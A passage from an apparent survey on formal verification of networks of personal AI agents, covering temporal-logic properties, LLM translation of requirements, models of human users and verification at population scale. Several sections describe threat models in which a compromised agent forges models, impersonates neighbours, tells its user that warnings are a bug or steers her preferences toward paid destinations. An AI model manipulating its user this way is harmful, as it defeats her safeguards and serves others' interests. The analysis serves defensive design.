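A designer can also formalise the individual properties that would make a PAIV trustworthy, rather than trust itself. The table lists the properties given at the start, plus fairness, which the European guidelines also include.

| Property | Possible formula | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to compromised agents | ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩G ¬*harm* | Expressible in ATL |
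| Eventual benefit | AF(*a* ∧ *b*) | Expressible in CTL |
| Continued human control | AG ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩X *stopped* | Expressible in ATL |
| Privacy | AG(¬K_Ben *north* ∧ ¬K_Ben ¬*north*) | Expressible with knowledge operators |
| Explainability | AG(*rerouted* → K_Ana *jam* ∨ K_Ana *roadworks*) | Only through a proxy |
| Fairness | AG(Ana's and Ben's quality differ by at most 1) | Only through a proxy |
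| Reliance that matches actual reliability | AG(B_Ana(X *good*) > 0.7 → P(X *good*) > 0.7) | Only through a proxy |
| Accountability | – | No agreed formal definition |

The four expressible properties concern what agents can do or find out. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm or as a good prediction, but the rest of each formula has an exact meaning that fits the promise reasonably well. The human control formula, for example, means that Ana can always stop the exchange of models in the next step, whatever her PAIV does. PRTL\* could also express a stronger privacy formula, in which Ben is never more than, say, 60% confident that Ana lives in the north.

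The explainability formula is true if Ana always knows whether a jam or roadworks caused a detour. In this kind of logic, an agent knows whatever follows from the information it has. A 40-page log would satisfy the formula if the cause was somewhere in it, even if Ana couldn't understand any of it. The formula checks that she has the information, which is necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient.

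Fairness, by contrast, has too many possible formulas. Suppose Ana's predictions start at quality 2 and Ben's at 0, and after an exchange both are at 2. Equal quality and equal gains are both easy to formalise, but this exchange satisfies only the first, because Ben gained 2 and Ana gained nothing. We can't use logic to determine which of the two the designers promised.

The reliance formula means that whenever Ana is more than 70% confident of a good route, the real probability is also above 70%. In the worked example, the formula is false after the badly trained PAIV's lucky first route, as it should be. It is still a proxy because it models Ana as updating her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which the real Ana probably doesn't do.

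### Responsibility and accountability

Part of accountability is easy to express. A knowledge operator can state the requirement that, after every bad forecast, an auditor knows which PAIV supplied it. It is difficult to express who should answer for the harm.

ATL suggests a definition of responsibility: an agent is responsible for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent could have prevented it. Suppose Ben's PAIV forges a model, Carla's passes it on without testing it, Ana's merges it, and Ana misses her flight. If each of the three PAIVs could have prevented this, all three are responsible, and the definition doesn't distinguish the forger from the careless messenger or the victim.

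In other cases it makes no individual responsible. In the earlier inspection game, neither Ana's PAIV nor the attacker can guarantee safety alone, so neither is responsible when harm occurs. Only the attacker and victim together could have prevented it, but blaming them jointly is absurd. The result changes if the formal model also lets the attacker do nothing, so it depends on which options the modeller happened to include. It is also unclear whether a PAIV "could have prevented" a harm if doing so would have required a lucky guess.

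Researchers have proposed more refined definitions, including some that assign degrees of responsibility to the members of a group. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah cite one such proposal but leave the connection between responsibility and trust to future work. Even a satisfactory definition would cover only who caused or could have prevented a harm. Law and contracts determine who must explain the harm to Ana or pay for her new ticket, and a designer would have to add those rules to the formal model by hand.

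### From wishes to formulas

Someone also has to write the formulas, and even experts can get this wrong, as the mismatch between prose and formula in the 2023 study of SAI showed. Ana couldn't write them. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could write them instead, in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*.

Two experts wrote 1,100 English requirements with matching ATL or ATL\* formulas. The researchers used 765 to train four small open-weight models and 218 to test them. The best small model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, translated 84% correctly, up from 46% before training. GPT-5.4, with a few examples in its prompt but no special training, reached 86%, which is not significantly different statistically from Qwen's result. Both scores are much higher than older ones for a related task, in which GPT-4o and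 a fine-tuned model translated descriptions of planning problems into formal ones. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of those translations had the right meaning.

At 86% accuracy, about one requirement in seven is still wrong. If errors were independent, a user with seven requirements would have all of them correct only about a third of the time.

Before training, the small models often made crude mistakes, such as writing CTL's "on all paths" where the formula needed a coalition. The remaining errors were subtler:

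- They misread sentences with "every". "Every PAIV can keep its predictions good" may mean that each PAIV can do so alone, even if all the others attack it, or that all of them can do so together. The benchmark requires both formulas, and the models often gave one or blended the two. On the 31 test sentences of this type, GPT-5.4 got 68% right and the best small model 63%.
- They failed to fill in what a sentence leaves out, as in "Ana's PAIV can stop the exchange, and Ben's can too".
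- They occasionally gave an ability to the wrong agent.

Misreading "every" is particularly risky for SAI. If the PAIVs in a network are safe only when they all cooperate, the network still satisfies the weaker formula, and a user who meant the stronger one would be wrongly reassured.

The accuracy figures are estimates, because correct translations can look different and the researchers used another language model to judge them. They chose Llama-3.3-70B, whose judgments matched those of human experts on 82% of a sample selected to include many disputed cases. GPT-5.4's judgments matched on only 57%, mostly because it rejected harmless name changes, such as *patient_discharged* for *discharged*.

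Aruta and colleagues have connected their translator to VITAMIN, so a user can type a requirement in English and have it checked. VITAMIN rejects formulas with faulty syntax, but this check doesn't catch a well-formed formula about the wrong coalition. The translator also doesn't cover knowledge or belief, so an expert would still have to write the formulas for privacy, explainability and Ana's trust in her PAIV.

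## Whether the people in the system can be modelled

Even a perfectly translated formula about Ana can be checked only against a formal model that includes her. The SAI project promised quantifiable models of human behaviour, but the published checks include only PAIVs and attackers. Researchers who verify voting systems, medical devices and robots have had to model people, mostly in one of three ways: as able to do anything, as following a fixed procedure, or as acting with estimated probabilities.

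### Three descriptions of the same person

Suppose Ana's PAIV proposes a car park and shows her the price. Ana can read the price or approve without reading it. She doesn't want to pay more than €10, and she will refuse a higher price if she notices it.

The most cautious formal model lets Ana take any available action at any time. Any property that holds in this model holds for every user, however careless or confused. This works well for rules that software can enforce alone, such as "no money goes out without an approval". But "Ana never pays more than €10" is false in this model, because she might approve a €30 parking charge without looking. The designers could make it true by blocking all payments above €10, but then Ana couldn't park on a day when every space costs €12.

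If the formal model instead has Ana always read the price and approve only if it is at most €10, the property is true. The proof covers only a user who never deviates from this procedure. It no longer applies once Ana approves a payment at a red light without reading the price, and it doesn't show how likely that is.

Probabilities can supply that. Suppose 5% of proposals cost more than €10 and Ana reads nine prices out of ten, regardless of the price. Her chance of overpaying is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% per trip. Over 100 trips, her chance of overpaying at least once is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. If she actually reads only half the prices, it is about 92%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the result is accurate only if the estimate of how often she reads prices is accurate.

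Such estimates can come from records or from experts. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey, describes a study of diabetes patients who use insulin pumps. The researchers used machine learning to extract typical patterns of behaviour from clinical data, then used a model checker to analyse how each pattern affects a patient's glucose. A study of a pharmacy's procedures converted expert opinions about working conditions into rates of human error. Records of real users are the better source, but they describe people using the system that existed at the time. A new kind of network has no such records, and its users' behaviour may change over time. Ana, for example, may read fewer prices after a year without a bad one.

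### Plans short enough to follow

Another approach is to ask whether Ana *could* protect herself with a plan simple enough to remember, rather than to predict what she will do. An ordinary ATL strategy assigns an action to every state, so it may be a table with millions of entries. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano argue in *Natural Strategic Ability* that people are very bad at carrying out such plans and unlikely to think of them in the first place.

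They propose *natural strategies*, which are ordered lists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do this action". The person goes down the list and follows the first rule that applies. The last rule always applies, so the list never leaves her without an action. The size of a list is the number of symbols in its conditions, counting each fact and each "and", "or" and "not". Their logic, NatATL, adds a limit to the ATL operator:

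> ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤kγ is true if coalition *A* has rule lists of total size at most *k* that guarantee γ, whatever the others do.

Their main example is a customer at a ticket machine, who can use this list:

1. If you have paid, wait.
2. If you have a ticket, wait.
3. If there is an error, wait.
4. If you have selected a ticket, pay.
5. Otherwise, select a ticket.

Each condition counts as one symbol, including "otherwise", so the list has size 5. No list of size 4 works on this machine. The formula ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩≤5 F *ticket* is therefore true and ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩≤4 F *ticket* is false.

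The measure has some support from psychology. Jamroga and colleagues cite experiments in which the difficulty people had with a concept was often proportional to the length of the shortest logical formula for it. But those experiments were about learning concepts, and following a plan in heavy traffic may be difficult for other reasons.

The limit applies only to the coalition, and everyone else can still do anything. This suits SAI because malicious code in Ben's PAIV doesn't have to use strategies that are easy to remember.

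A strategy can exist and still be far too long for a person to follow. Suppose Ana's PAIV asks her to accept or reject each incoming model and shows only the sender's name. There are 200 senders, and a published list names 60 of them as compromised. Ana wants to reject every model from those 60 and accept the rest. Let *right* mean that all her decisions so far have been correct. In ordinary ATL, ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩G *right* is true, because a strategy can store the correct answer for each name.

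In NatATL, the shortest list that works has one rule for each of the 60 compromised senders, followed by "otherwise, accept", which gives it size 61. If a list mentioned neither Ben, who is compromised, nor Carla, who is honest, Ana would have to treat them alike, so the list must name either all 60 compromised senders or all 140 honest ones. The formula is therefore false with a limit of 10, which is already generous for someone about to drive off.

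The designers could solve this by having the PAIV display a warning next to compromised senders. Ana's list would then be "if there is a warning, reject; otherwise, accept", which has size 2. The PAIV would have to get the warnings right, but software is much better than Ana at comparing names with a list.

Later versions of the logic allow for uncertainty. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) lets actions fail with a given probability, so one could check whether Ana has a short list of rules that keeps the chance of harm below 1%. If her rules don't involve random choices, this check is in the complexity class Δ₂ᴾ, the same class as checking ATL for agents with imperfect information and no memory. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025) adds facts that can be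 partly true and actions that use up resources.

### What voters would have to do

The most detailed application is to electronic voting. *How to Measure Usable Security* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone, 2021) studies vVote, a system used in the 2014 state election in Victoria, Australia. Each ballot lists the candidates in a random order. The voter marks her choice, destroys the list of names and keeps a receipt that shows only the marks and a code for the order. After the election, she can compare the receipt with a public website to check that nobody has changed her vote.

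This protects an election only if enough voters make the comparison, and the study cites preliminary evidence that few do. Its formal model therefore lets voters skip steps, even compulsory ones, and wait as long as they like. A requirement that every voter checks her vote on every path through the model would be false. It would also be wrong, because voters should be able to check but not be forced to. The researchers instead asked how long a list of rules a voter needs to complete the check.

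| What the voter does | Size of rule list | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, then checks the receipt on the website | 17 | 12 |
| The same, plus two optional checks at the polling station | 24 | 16 |
| Votes, then compares the serial number and the preferences separately | 21 | 16 |
| Votes, then compares them symbol by symbol | 31 | Depends on their length |

*Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone, 2020), an earlier version of the study, gives a formula for the last row. In its slightly simpler model, the voter needs 9 + (2*n* + 1) + (2*m* + 1) steps, where *n* is the number of symbols in the serial number and *m* is the number of candidates. A ten-symbol number and 20 candidates would require 71 steps, most of them looking back and forth between a piece of paper and a screen.

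The first two rows are at the same level of detail, so comparing them is reasonable. The optional checks are meant to add security but make the plan longer, so more voters may give up on it. The first, third and fourth rows, however, describe essentially the same behaviour in increasing detail, and the size nearly doubles, from 17 to 31. The researchers accept that without a common reference model their numbers are "rather arbitrary". A designer could use such numbers to compare two versions of a PAIV's consent screen, if the same person modelled both, but not to set a universal limit on what Ana can manage.

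The researchers also wrote the lists by hand. In the earlier version, they used UPPAAL to confirm that each of that version's four lists reaches its goal on every path. This shows that a list of that size is enough, but a shorter one might also work. The counts come from formal models of voters, not from watching people vote.

The lists also show how a plan can satisfy its formula without protecting the voter. At the polling station, she must check that the printout matches her choice, but in the first list she carries on in the same way whether or not it does. The formula requires only that she eventually gets a result from the website, so the plan passes verification in UPPAAL. Berthon and colleagues use a seven-rule version in which the voter cancels her vote if a check of its signature fails, which is closer to what a designer would want.

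The voting studies let a voter's rules mention only facts that the voter can observe, and SAI would need the same restriction. The original definition allows any fact named in the formal model, so "if the incoming model is forged, reject it" would count as a very short plan for Ana, even though she cannot tell whether a model is forged.

The researchers also measured attacks. If a voter cooperates with a coercer, the two need lists with a total size of 18 to get her receipt to the coercer. The researchers caution that the need for such a complicated plan may deter a bullying relative but offers little protection against a skilled attacker with almost unlimited resources.

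### Searching for a plan with a language model

Finding a short plan automatically is hard because there are so many candidates. With 20 facts and five actions, there are 100 rules that test a single fact, and 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, ordered lists of ten such rules. Aruta, Malvone and Murano (2024), in *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, added NatATL to the VITAMIN tool, but checkers of this kind generate the possible lists.

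The earlier experiment, in which the language model Qwen3-32B proposed rules and VITAMIN checked them, was an attempt to avoid that search. Aruta and colleagues assembled 4,211 test problems, each with a formal model, a coalition, a goal and a size limit. Five experts wrote the initial problems, and the researchers produced the rest through changes such as renaming agents, changing limits and adding obstacles, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests. The largest problem had a coalition of 11 agents and a size limit of 100, or about nine symbols per agent, so each agent's rules still had to be fairly simple. On very small problems the older, exhaustive method was much faster. With six states, it took about 0.8 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for the new method.

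When VITAMIN certifies a list of rules, it proves that anyone who follows them exactly will reach the goal in the formal model, whatever the agents outside the coalition do. It doesn't prove that Ana would think of the list, remember it or want to follow it. The experiment tested the rules against a checker, and no person had to use them.

Because a failed search proves nothing by itself, the researchers also ran an ordinary ATL check, which puts no limit on the size of a strategy. If this check finds no strategy that reaches the goal, no short list can reach it either, but if it finds one, a short list may or may not exist. In the example with 200 senders and a limit of 10, the ATL check would be positive and Qwen would correctly find nothing, yet the experiment would score this as a failure. Some of the recorded misses may be of this kind, so the true accuracy could be somewhat higher than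 the reported 92%.

### Teams of people and robots

Robotics researchers have more experience including people in formal models, because a robot that works beside someone can injure them. In *Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations*, Webster, Dennis and colleagues (2020) modelled astronauts and rovers in Brahms, a language for describing how people and machines work together, and verified the models. Brahms represents a person as an agent with beliefs and rules for when to start an activity. This is more flexible than a fixed sequence of steps, and it suits astronauts, who train for years to follow procedures. It would suit Ana much less, since nobody has trained her to use her PAIV.

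Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied a robot that hands an object to a person. They compared a formal model, analysed with the probabilistic model checker PRISM, against a physical simulation and laboratory experiments. When these gave different success rates for the handover, the researchers looked for the reason and corrected whichever was at fault.

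This is probably the best method for SAI to copy, because each source of evidence can expose errors in the others. But the researchers assumed a person who was familiar with the robot and wanted the handover to succeed, which leaves out beginners, distracted people and anyone who wants to cause trouble. They also revised their models to reach agreement on the success rate, so the agreement shows only that the models can describe the experiments already done. Only new experiments with other people would show whether the models can predict.

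Two studies from 2026 avoid predicting the person. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) treats the person only as a source of commands. A language model translates each command into a temporal logic formula with time limits. A program then computes the starting positions from which the robot could carry out the command despite disturbances such as wind. If the robot can't carry it out, the language model generates an explanation of which part is impossible. In one test with an impossible mission, GPT-4o classified the mission as feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave no clear answer. The program correctly rejected the mission every time.

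The program checks the parts of a command separately, so it could approve "be at the north gate at noon and at the south gate at noon" because each half is possible. It checks whether a command is feasible, but not whether the translation matches what the person meant. If Ana asks for the cheapest car park and the language model writes a formula for the nearest, the check will still succeed.

In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalised the safety requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. They turned 146 requirements in ordinary English, derived from an analysis of what could go wrong, into 117 distinct formal ones. The person appears in these mainly as a source of events that the robot must respond to. For example, if the robot loses track of the user, it must stop moving at once. If a collision looks possible, it must pause and remind the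 user to keep still. This second requirement doesn't depend on whether the user obeys, so it still applies to someone who ignores every instruction.

Formalising the requirements exposed a conflict. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately if it was ambiguous or risky, while others required it to consult several kinds of input before confirming. The researchers also had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. An expert who had run dressing experiments in the laboratory supplied these values, so experience with real people influenced the result only through one person's judgement. The study checked the requirements for conflicts, but it did not verify a model of the user or compare one with real users.

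### How a PAIV could change its user

All these methods describe a person whose way of behaving is fixed in advance, even if it is partly random. A PAIV that talks to Ana every day could change how she behaves, which could undermine a correct proof in at least three ways.

Ana might come to rely on her PAIV too much. If a year of good proposals leads her to read half the prices instead of nine out of ten, her chance of overpaying at least once in 100 trips rises from 39% to 92%. A formal model could include this by making her chance of reading a price depend on how recent proposals turned out, but someone would have to measure how quickly people become careless. Designers also can't assume a warning would restore her old habits, since many of the attempts to improve reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had no effect or made reliance worse.

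A compromised PAIV might also persuade her. Suppose Ana follows the two-rule plan and rejects models that carry a warning, and her PAIV tells her that the warnings are a known bug. This changes nothing in the formal model, because her rules don't mention what the PAIV tells her, so the proof that she is protected remains valid. But the real Ana may stop rejecting the models. A modeller could allow messages to change her rules, but if any message can change any rule, Ana might once again do anything, and most of the useful guarantees become false. To restore them, the modeller would need to know which messages persuade which people.

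Her goals may change too. The formula ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩≤10 F *arrived* means that Ana has a simple way to reach her destination, and it takes the destination as given. Suppose her PAIV keeps suggesting a shopping centre whose owner pays for the recommendation, until she prefers it to the shops near her home. She arrives every time, so every journey satisfies the formula. A more complex formula could refer to whatever Ana wants on the day, but it would still be true if the PAIV had chosen what she wants.

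## Whether results for a few agents hold for a population

Even a perfect formal model of Ana would describe only one user, and her city may have a million. The published checks of SAI covered at most nine agents. In the unabstracted models that Jamroga and colleagues built in 2024, each added agent multiplied the number of states by about 65. If that rate continued, ten agents would produce about 2 × 10¹⁸ states. At one byte per state, storing them would take two billion gigabytes of memory. Abstraction slows this growth but doesn't stop it, so nobody can check a city of PAIVs by going through its states.

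A result that holds for a few agents can fail when there are more. Suppose a side street has room for 50 cars and every PAIV sends its owner there. The street jams once there are 51 PAIVs, so checking the system with 50 or fewer would miss the problem.

Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example with much smaller numbers. Robots attack a target they can reach only through one of two waypoints. A cannon blocks one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and fires at the other, and each blast destroys at least one robot there but perhaps not all. A single attacker can't get through, but two that move together might. The defence would therefore pass a check with one attacker even though it can fail against two.

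### Proofs that cover any number of agents

In *parameterised verification*, the user describes one agent as a template, and the checker has to decide whether a formula holds for every number of copies. No algorithm can do this for all systems, so researchers look for classes of systems for which one can.

Many of their results rely on a *cutoff* number of agents. If a property holds for every system with up to that many agents, it also holds for every larger system, so a checker only needs to examine the systems up to the cutoff. For the side street, the cutoff must be at least 51.

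Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, found a class of systems with a very small cutoff, equal to the number of agents that the formula mentions. The agents in these systems are identical, and each action involves either all of them at once or exactly one. Agents may also do nothing at any time. The formulas describe what happens on all paths and may refer to what agents know, but they can't include the operator "next", which could be used to count the agents.

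Suppose the formula is "whenever one PAIV is paused, every other PAIV is paused too". It mentions two PAIVs at a time, so checking a network of two should be enough. The proof compares that network with a larger one:

1. All the PAIVs are copies of one template, so swapping their names changes nothing. If the formula holds for Ana's PAIV and Ben's, it holds for every pair.
2. Take any path of the large network and erase every PAIV except Ana's and Ben's. An action that an erased PAIV took alone becomes a moment in which nothing happens. An action that everyone took together becomes one that Ana's and Ben's PAIVs take together. What remains is a possible path of the two-agent network.
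3. Now take any path of the two-agent network and add the missing PAIVs as imitators of Ana's. Whenever hers acts alone, each imitator takes the same action straight afterwards. The imitators are then in the same local state as Ana's PAIV when the next joint action comes, so they can take part in it and don't block it.
4. Every path of one network therefore has a match in the other. Ana's and Ben's PAIVs go through the same states in the same order, and only the pauses differ in length. A formula without "next" can't detect that difference, so the verdict is the same.

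Kouvaros and Lomuscio added the method to MCMAS and tested it on robots with faulty position sensors. They wanted to verify that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region. The new version checked two robots in under 0.1 seconds, which was enough to decide the property for any number of robots. Ordinary MCMAS hadn't finished building the model for 90 robots after an hour.

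The theorem agrees with the side-street example, where the property "no 51 PAIVs are ever in the street at once" mentions 51 agents and so has a cutoff of 51. The method works best for properties of one or two agents, such as "a paused PAIV never sends a model". It is less useful for SAI's promised benefits. Agents may always do nothing, so a formula such as "eventually everyone's predictions are good" fails for the same reason as in the first model of Ana and Ben, unless it explicitly excludes endless waiting.

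### Why the ring results don't cover SAI

In the SAI ring that Kurpiewski and colleagues modelled, sharing involves exactly two neighbours, not one PAIV or all of them. Erasing a PAIV would also leave a gap in the ring, so step 2 of the proof fails.

Cutoff theorems exist for rings, but they make a different assumption. In a classic result by Emerson and Namjoshi, identical processes pass a single *token* around a one-way ring. The token is a permission, for instance to use a shared printer, and carries no data. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) extends this work to other networks and gives a cutoff of 2*k* for rings, where *k* is the number of processes in the formula. According to a footnote, 2*k* is correct only if the formula doesn't mix "for every process" with "for some process". For properties of a single process, *Parameterized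 Synthesis Case Study* (2014) also gives a cutoff of 2.

A formula that names *k* processes can't describe what the others do. Between two named processes, it matters only whether there are any others, because the token may then take longer to arrive. One stand-in can therefore replace any number of them. A ring with *k* named processes has at most *k* gaps, so *k* named processes and *k* stand-ins are enough, which gives the number 2*k*.

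This argument fails when the message carries a value that each process can change. Suppose PAIVs merge models by averaging, and Ana's model, with quality 2, passes through a line of PAIVs whose models have quality 0. The first ends up with quality 1, the next with 0.5 and the one after that with 0.25. The number of PAIVs in a gap affects what arrives at the other end, so one stand-in can't replace them all.

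Aminof and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable even when the token carries only one bit and the property has the form "nothing bad ever happens". A long ring of this kind can act as a computer, with each process storing part of the memory. Verifying such a property would therefore require solving the halting problem, as in the undecidability proof for ATL.

Each SAI message carries one of three quality values, which is more than one bit can encode. SAI also has no single token, because several pairs of PAIVs can share models independently. The ring theorems therefore give no reason to think that a verdict on five PAIVs holds for fifty.

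Someone might still find a proof for SAI's protocol in particular, and some properties are easy to prove. If PAIVs keep the higher of two qualities when they merge models, no exchange can lower a PAIV's quality, and this holds for any number of PAIVs in any network. If they average the two qualities instead, an exchange can lower the quality of the better PAIV, even in a network of only two.

The proposed trust topologies, which determine whose models each PAIV accepts, could add another difficulty if PAIVs can change them while the system runs. Such PAIVs resemble the "direction-aware" processes that Aminof and colleagues studied, which choose where to send the token or where to receive it from. The general problem is undecidable for these processes even if the token carries no data. A fixed trust topology doesn't add this difficulty because it is just a different network.

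### Methods that don't need a cutoff

Felli and colleagues avoid cutoffs by describing the whole population with one formula. They represent it as a table with one row per agent and an unspecified number of rows. Suppose a designer wants to know whether two PAIVs can ever reserve the same parking space. The method works backward:

1. Start with the formula "some two rows show the same reservation".
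2. Compute a formula for all the states from which one step could lead there, and add it.
3. If the result includes the starting state, the system is unsafe for some number of agents.
4. If the last step added nothing new, the system is safe for every number. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 use a solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), which decides whether logical formulas about such tables can be true. The search might never end, but Felli and colleagues give a condition on how the rules are written that guarantees it will. They also built SAFE, an interface that translates a description of the agents into input for an existing model checker.

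Their method, like the UPPAAL checks of SAI, determines whether a bad state is reachable, not whether some agents have a strategy to prevent it.

Bertrand, Bouyer and Majumdar (2020) study strategies in games whose players don't know how many of them there are. At the start, the environment secretly picks a number *k*. Each player has an identifying number and a plan, but only the plans of players 1 to *k* count. The players see which states the game passes through, and they have to stay safe whatever *k* is.

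In one of their examples, the game goes through one state if the number of players, *k*, is even and another if it is odd. Later, everyone must play *a* if *k* is even and *b* if it is odd. The players can't know in advance whether *k* is even or odd, but they can work it out from the state the game went through, so they have a winning strategy. PAIVs might similarly use congestion to infer roughly how many others are on the road.

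Bertrand and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide whether a safe strategy exists, using memory at most exponential in the size of the game. The strategy may also need exponential memory. Their work is probably the closest existing theory to ATL for a network of unknown size, but it assumes that all players see the same current state, which PAIVs with private data do not.

### Checking each part against assumptions about the rest

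*Assume-guarantee reasoning* splits a large verification problem into smaller ones. STV+AGR uses it to check each agent against a smaller model of its surroundings, called an *assumption*. The assumption must allow everything the other agents can do.

Kurpiewski and colleagues designed the tool to generate these assumptions automatically. It selects the agents linked to the examined agent through shared actions, combines them, and removes every variable that the examined agent doesn't read. For a coalition, the user gives each member its own goal, and the tool checks the goals one at a time. If every member can reach its own goal, the coalition can reach all the goals together.

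The researchers tested it on a model in which a coercer may punish voters. They checked whether one voter can avoid punishment unless she voted for candidate 1.

| Voters | States in the full model | States with an assumption | Time with an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 161 | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 12,167 | 1,127 | under 0.1 s |
| 4 | about 279,000 | 7,889 | 0.8 s |
| 5 | out of memory | about 55,200 | 11 s |

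Verification of the full model ran out of memory at four voters. Each added voter multiplies the number of states by 23 in the full model, but by only 7 in the reduced model. The reduced model still grows exponentially, and at ten voters it would have over 900 million states. The coalition also had only one member, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can combine the strategies of several agents.

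A ring of PAIVs could suit the method better, because Ana's PAIV receives models from only one neighbour. An assumption about that neighbour alone would not grow with the ring. The weakest assumption is that the neighbour may send anything, and anything Ana's PAIV can guarantee under that assumption holds in a ring of any size.

Stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions, and someone has to verify these too. Suppose PAIVs merge by averaging, each starts with a quality of at least 1, and we ignore training. Ana's PAIV stays at 1 or above if its neighbour never sends anything lower. The neighbour meets this condition if its own neighbour does the same, and so on around the ring back to Ana's. The argument isn't circular, because what each PAIV sends depends only on earlier exchanges. The average of two numbers that are at least 1 is also at least 1, so by induction every quality is at least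 1 after every exchange, for any number of PAIVs.

One impersonator that sends a model of quality 0 breaks the chain. Its victim's quality drops from 1 to 0.5, and the victim may then break its own promise to the next PAIV. The proof doesn't prevent this attack, but it identifies the assumption the designers have to defend.

### When safe agents are unsafe together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can each be harmless alone but dangerous together. Spera describes agents by their capabilities and by rules of the form "whoever has all of these capabilities also gets that one". The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything you can reach from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

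The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and the forbidden *f*, and one rule, which gives *f* to anyone with both *u*₁ and *u*₂:

> closure of {*u*₁} = {*u*₁}, which is safe
>
> closure of {*u*₂} = {*u*₂}, which is safe
>
> closure of {*u*₁, *u*₂} = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe

For example, Ben's PAIV might have data showing that a certain driver is away until Sunday, but not who the driver is. Carla's might be able to match that driver's journeys to an address. A burglar with information from both PAIVs could work out which house is empty, but information from either one alone would not be enough.

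Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon isn't new. It was already known in logic programming, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into dangerous ones. He presents his contribution as a precise account of the phenomenon for AI agents. He works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so he may have a commercial interest in the approach.

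The paper also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded or constructed tool-use tasks contained a step that required several capabilities jointly. The share was 47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other. In the first collection, an automatic rule identified these steps, and two people checked a sample. Similar studies of two further collections were pending. The figure shows that joint requirements are common, but it does not measure how often they lead to harm. Booking a trip, for example, may require both a flight search and a hotel search without causing harm.

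To check a group of agents, Spera proposes listing in advance all the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets of capabilities that become safe if any one capability is removed. A group is unsafe exactly when its members' combined capabilities include one of these sets. Spera claims that even recognising a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist. This appears to be a mistake, because one can compute the closure of the whole set, then compute it again with each capability left out in turn, and each computation is fast. The difficulty is that the list of minimal unsafe sets may be exponentially long.

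The theorem shows that checking each agent in isolation is not enough to declare the network safe. A runtime monitor that sees only one agent's actions has the same gap. The theorem does not refute assume-guarantee reasoning, which never examines an agent as if it were alone. To prove that Ben's PAIV can't contribute to *f*, a verifier would have to assume that no other agent supplies *u*₂. Carla's PAIV does supply it, so the proof correctly fails.

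Spera draws a different but fair contrast between assume-guarantee methods, which usually verify a fixed group of agents against a given property, and his own framework, which covers groups that keep gaining capabilities. In an open SAI network, a new PAIV could violate an assumption that held the day before. Someone would have to check each new PAIV against the assumptions behind the existing proofs.

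### What averages can hide

For very large populations, researchers often give up on covering every path and calculate probabilities instead. *Statistical model checking* simulates the system many times at random and counts how often the property holds. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the number of runs needed to estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, is

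> ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs, whether the network has ten PAIVs or a million. Each run takes longer in a larger network, but there is no state-space explosion.

However, the user has to supply a probability for every choice, including an attacker's, so the result no longer covers every possible attack. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If none of 18,400 runs fails, the failure rate could still be about 1 in 6,000.

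*Mean-field* methods go further and stop tracking individuals. They follow only the share of agents in each local state, with equations that become more accurate as the population grows. Suppose that at each step a randomly chosen PAIV looks at two others, also chosen at random. If both have good models or both have poor ones, it copies them. If *x* is the share of PAIVs with good models, the mean-field equation is

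> d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)*x*² − *x*(1 − *x*)² = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*x* − 1).

The first term counts PAIVs whose models change from poor to good, and the second counts those whose models change from good to poor. If more than half of the PAIVs start with good models, the equation predicts that all of them will end up with good models.

In a real network, bad luck can push the share of PAIVs with good models below half, after which the poor models will probably take over. In this simple model, if *i* of *N* PAIVs start with good models, the chance that all end up with poor ones is exactly the chance of getting at least *i* heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

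| PAIVs | Good at the start | Mean-field prediction | Chance that all end up poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | All good | 25% |
| 100 | 60 | All good | 2% |
| 1,000 | 600 | All good | About 1 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 510 | All good | 26% |

The mean-field prediction is very accurate for 1,000 PAIVs that start well above half, but misleading for small networks and for large ones near the threshold. In the last row, an average over many such networks would show 74% of PAIVs with good models, even though each network ends with either all good models or none.

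The table also assumes that the PAIVs' choices are independent. If one faulty update reached a fifth of them at the same moment, a network of any size that started at 60% would drop below half.

### Abrupt changes in mixed populations

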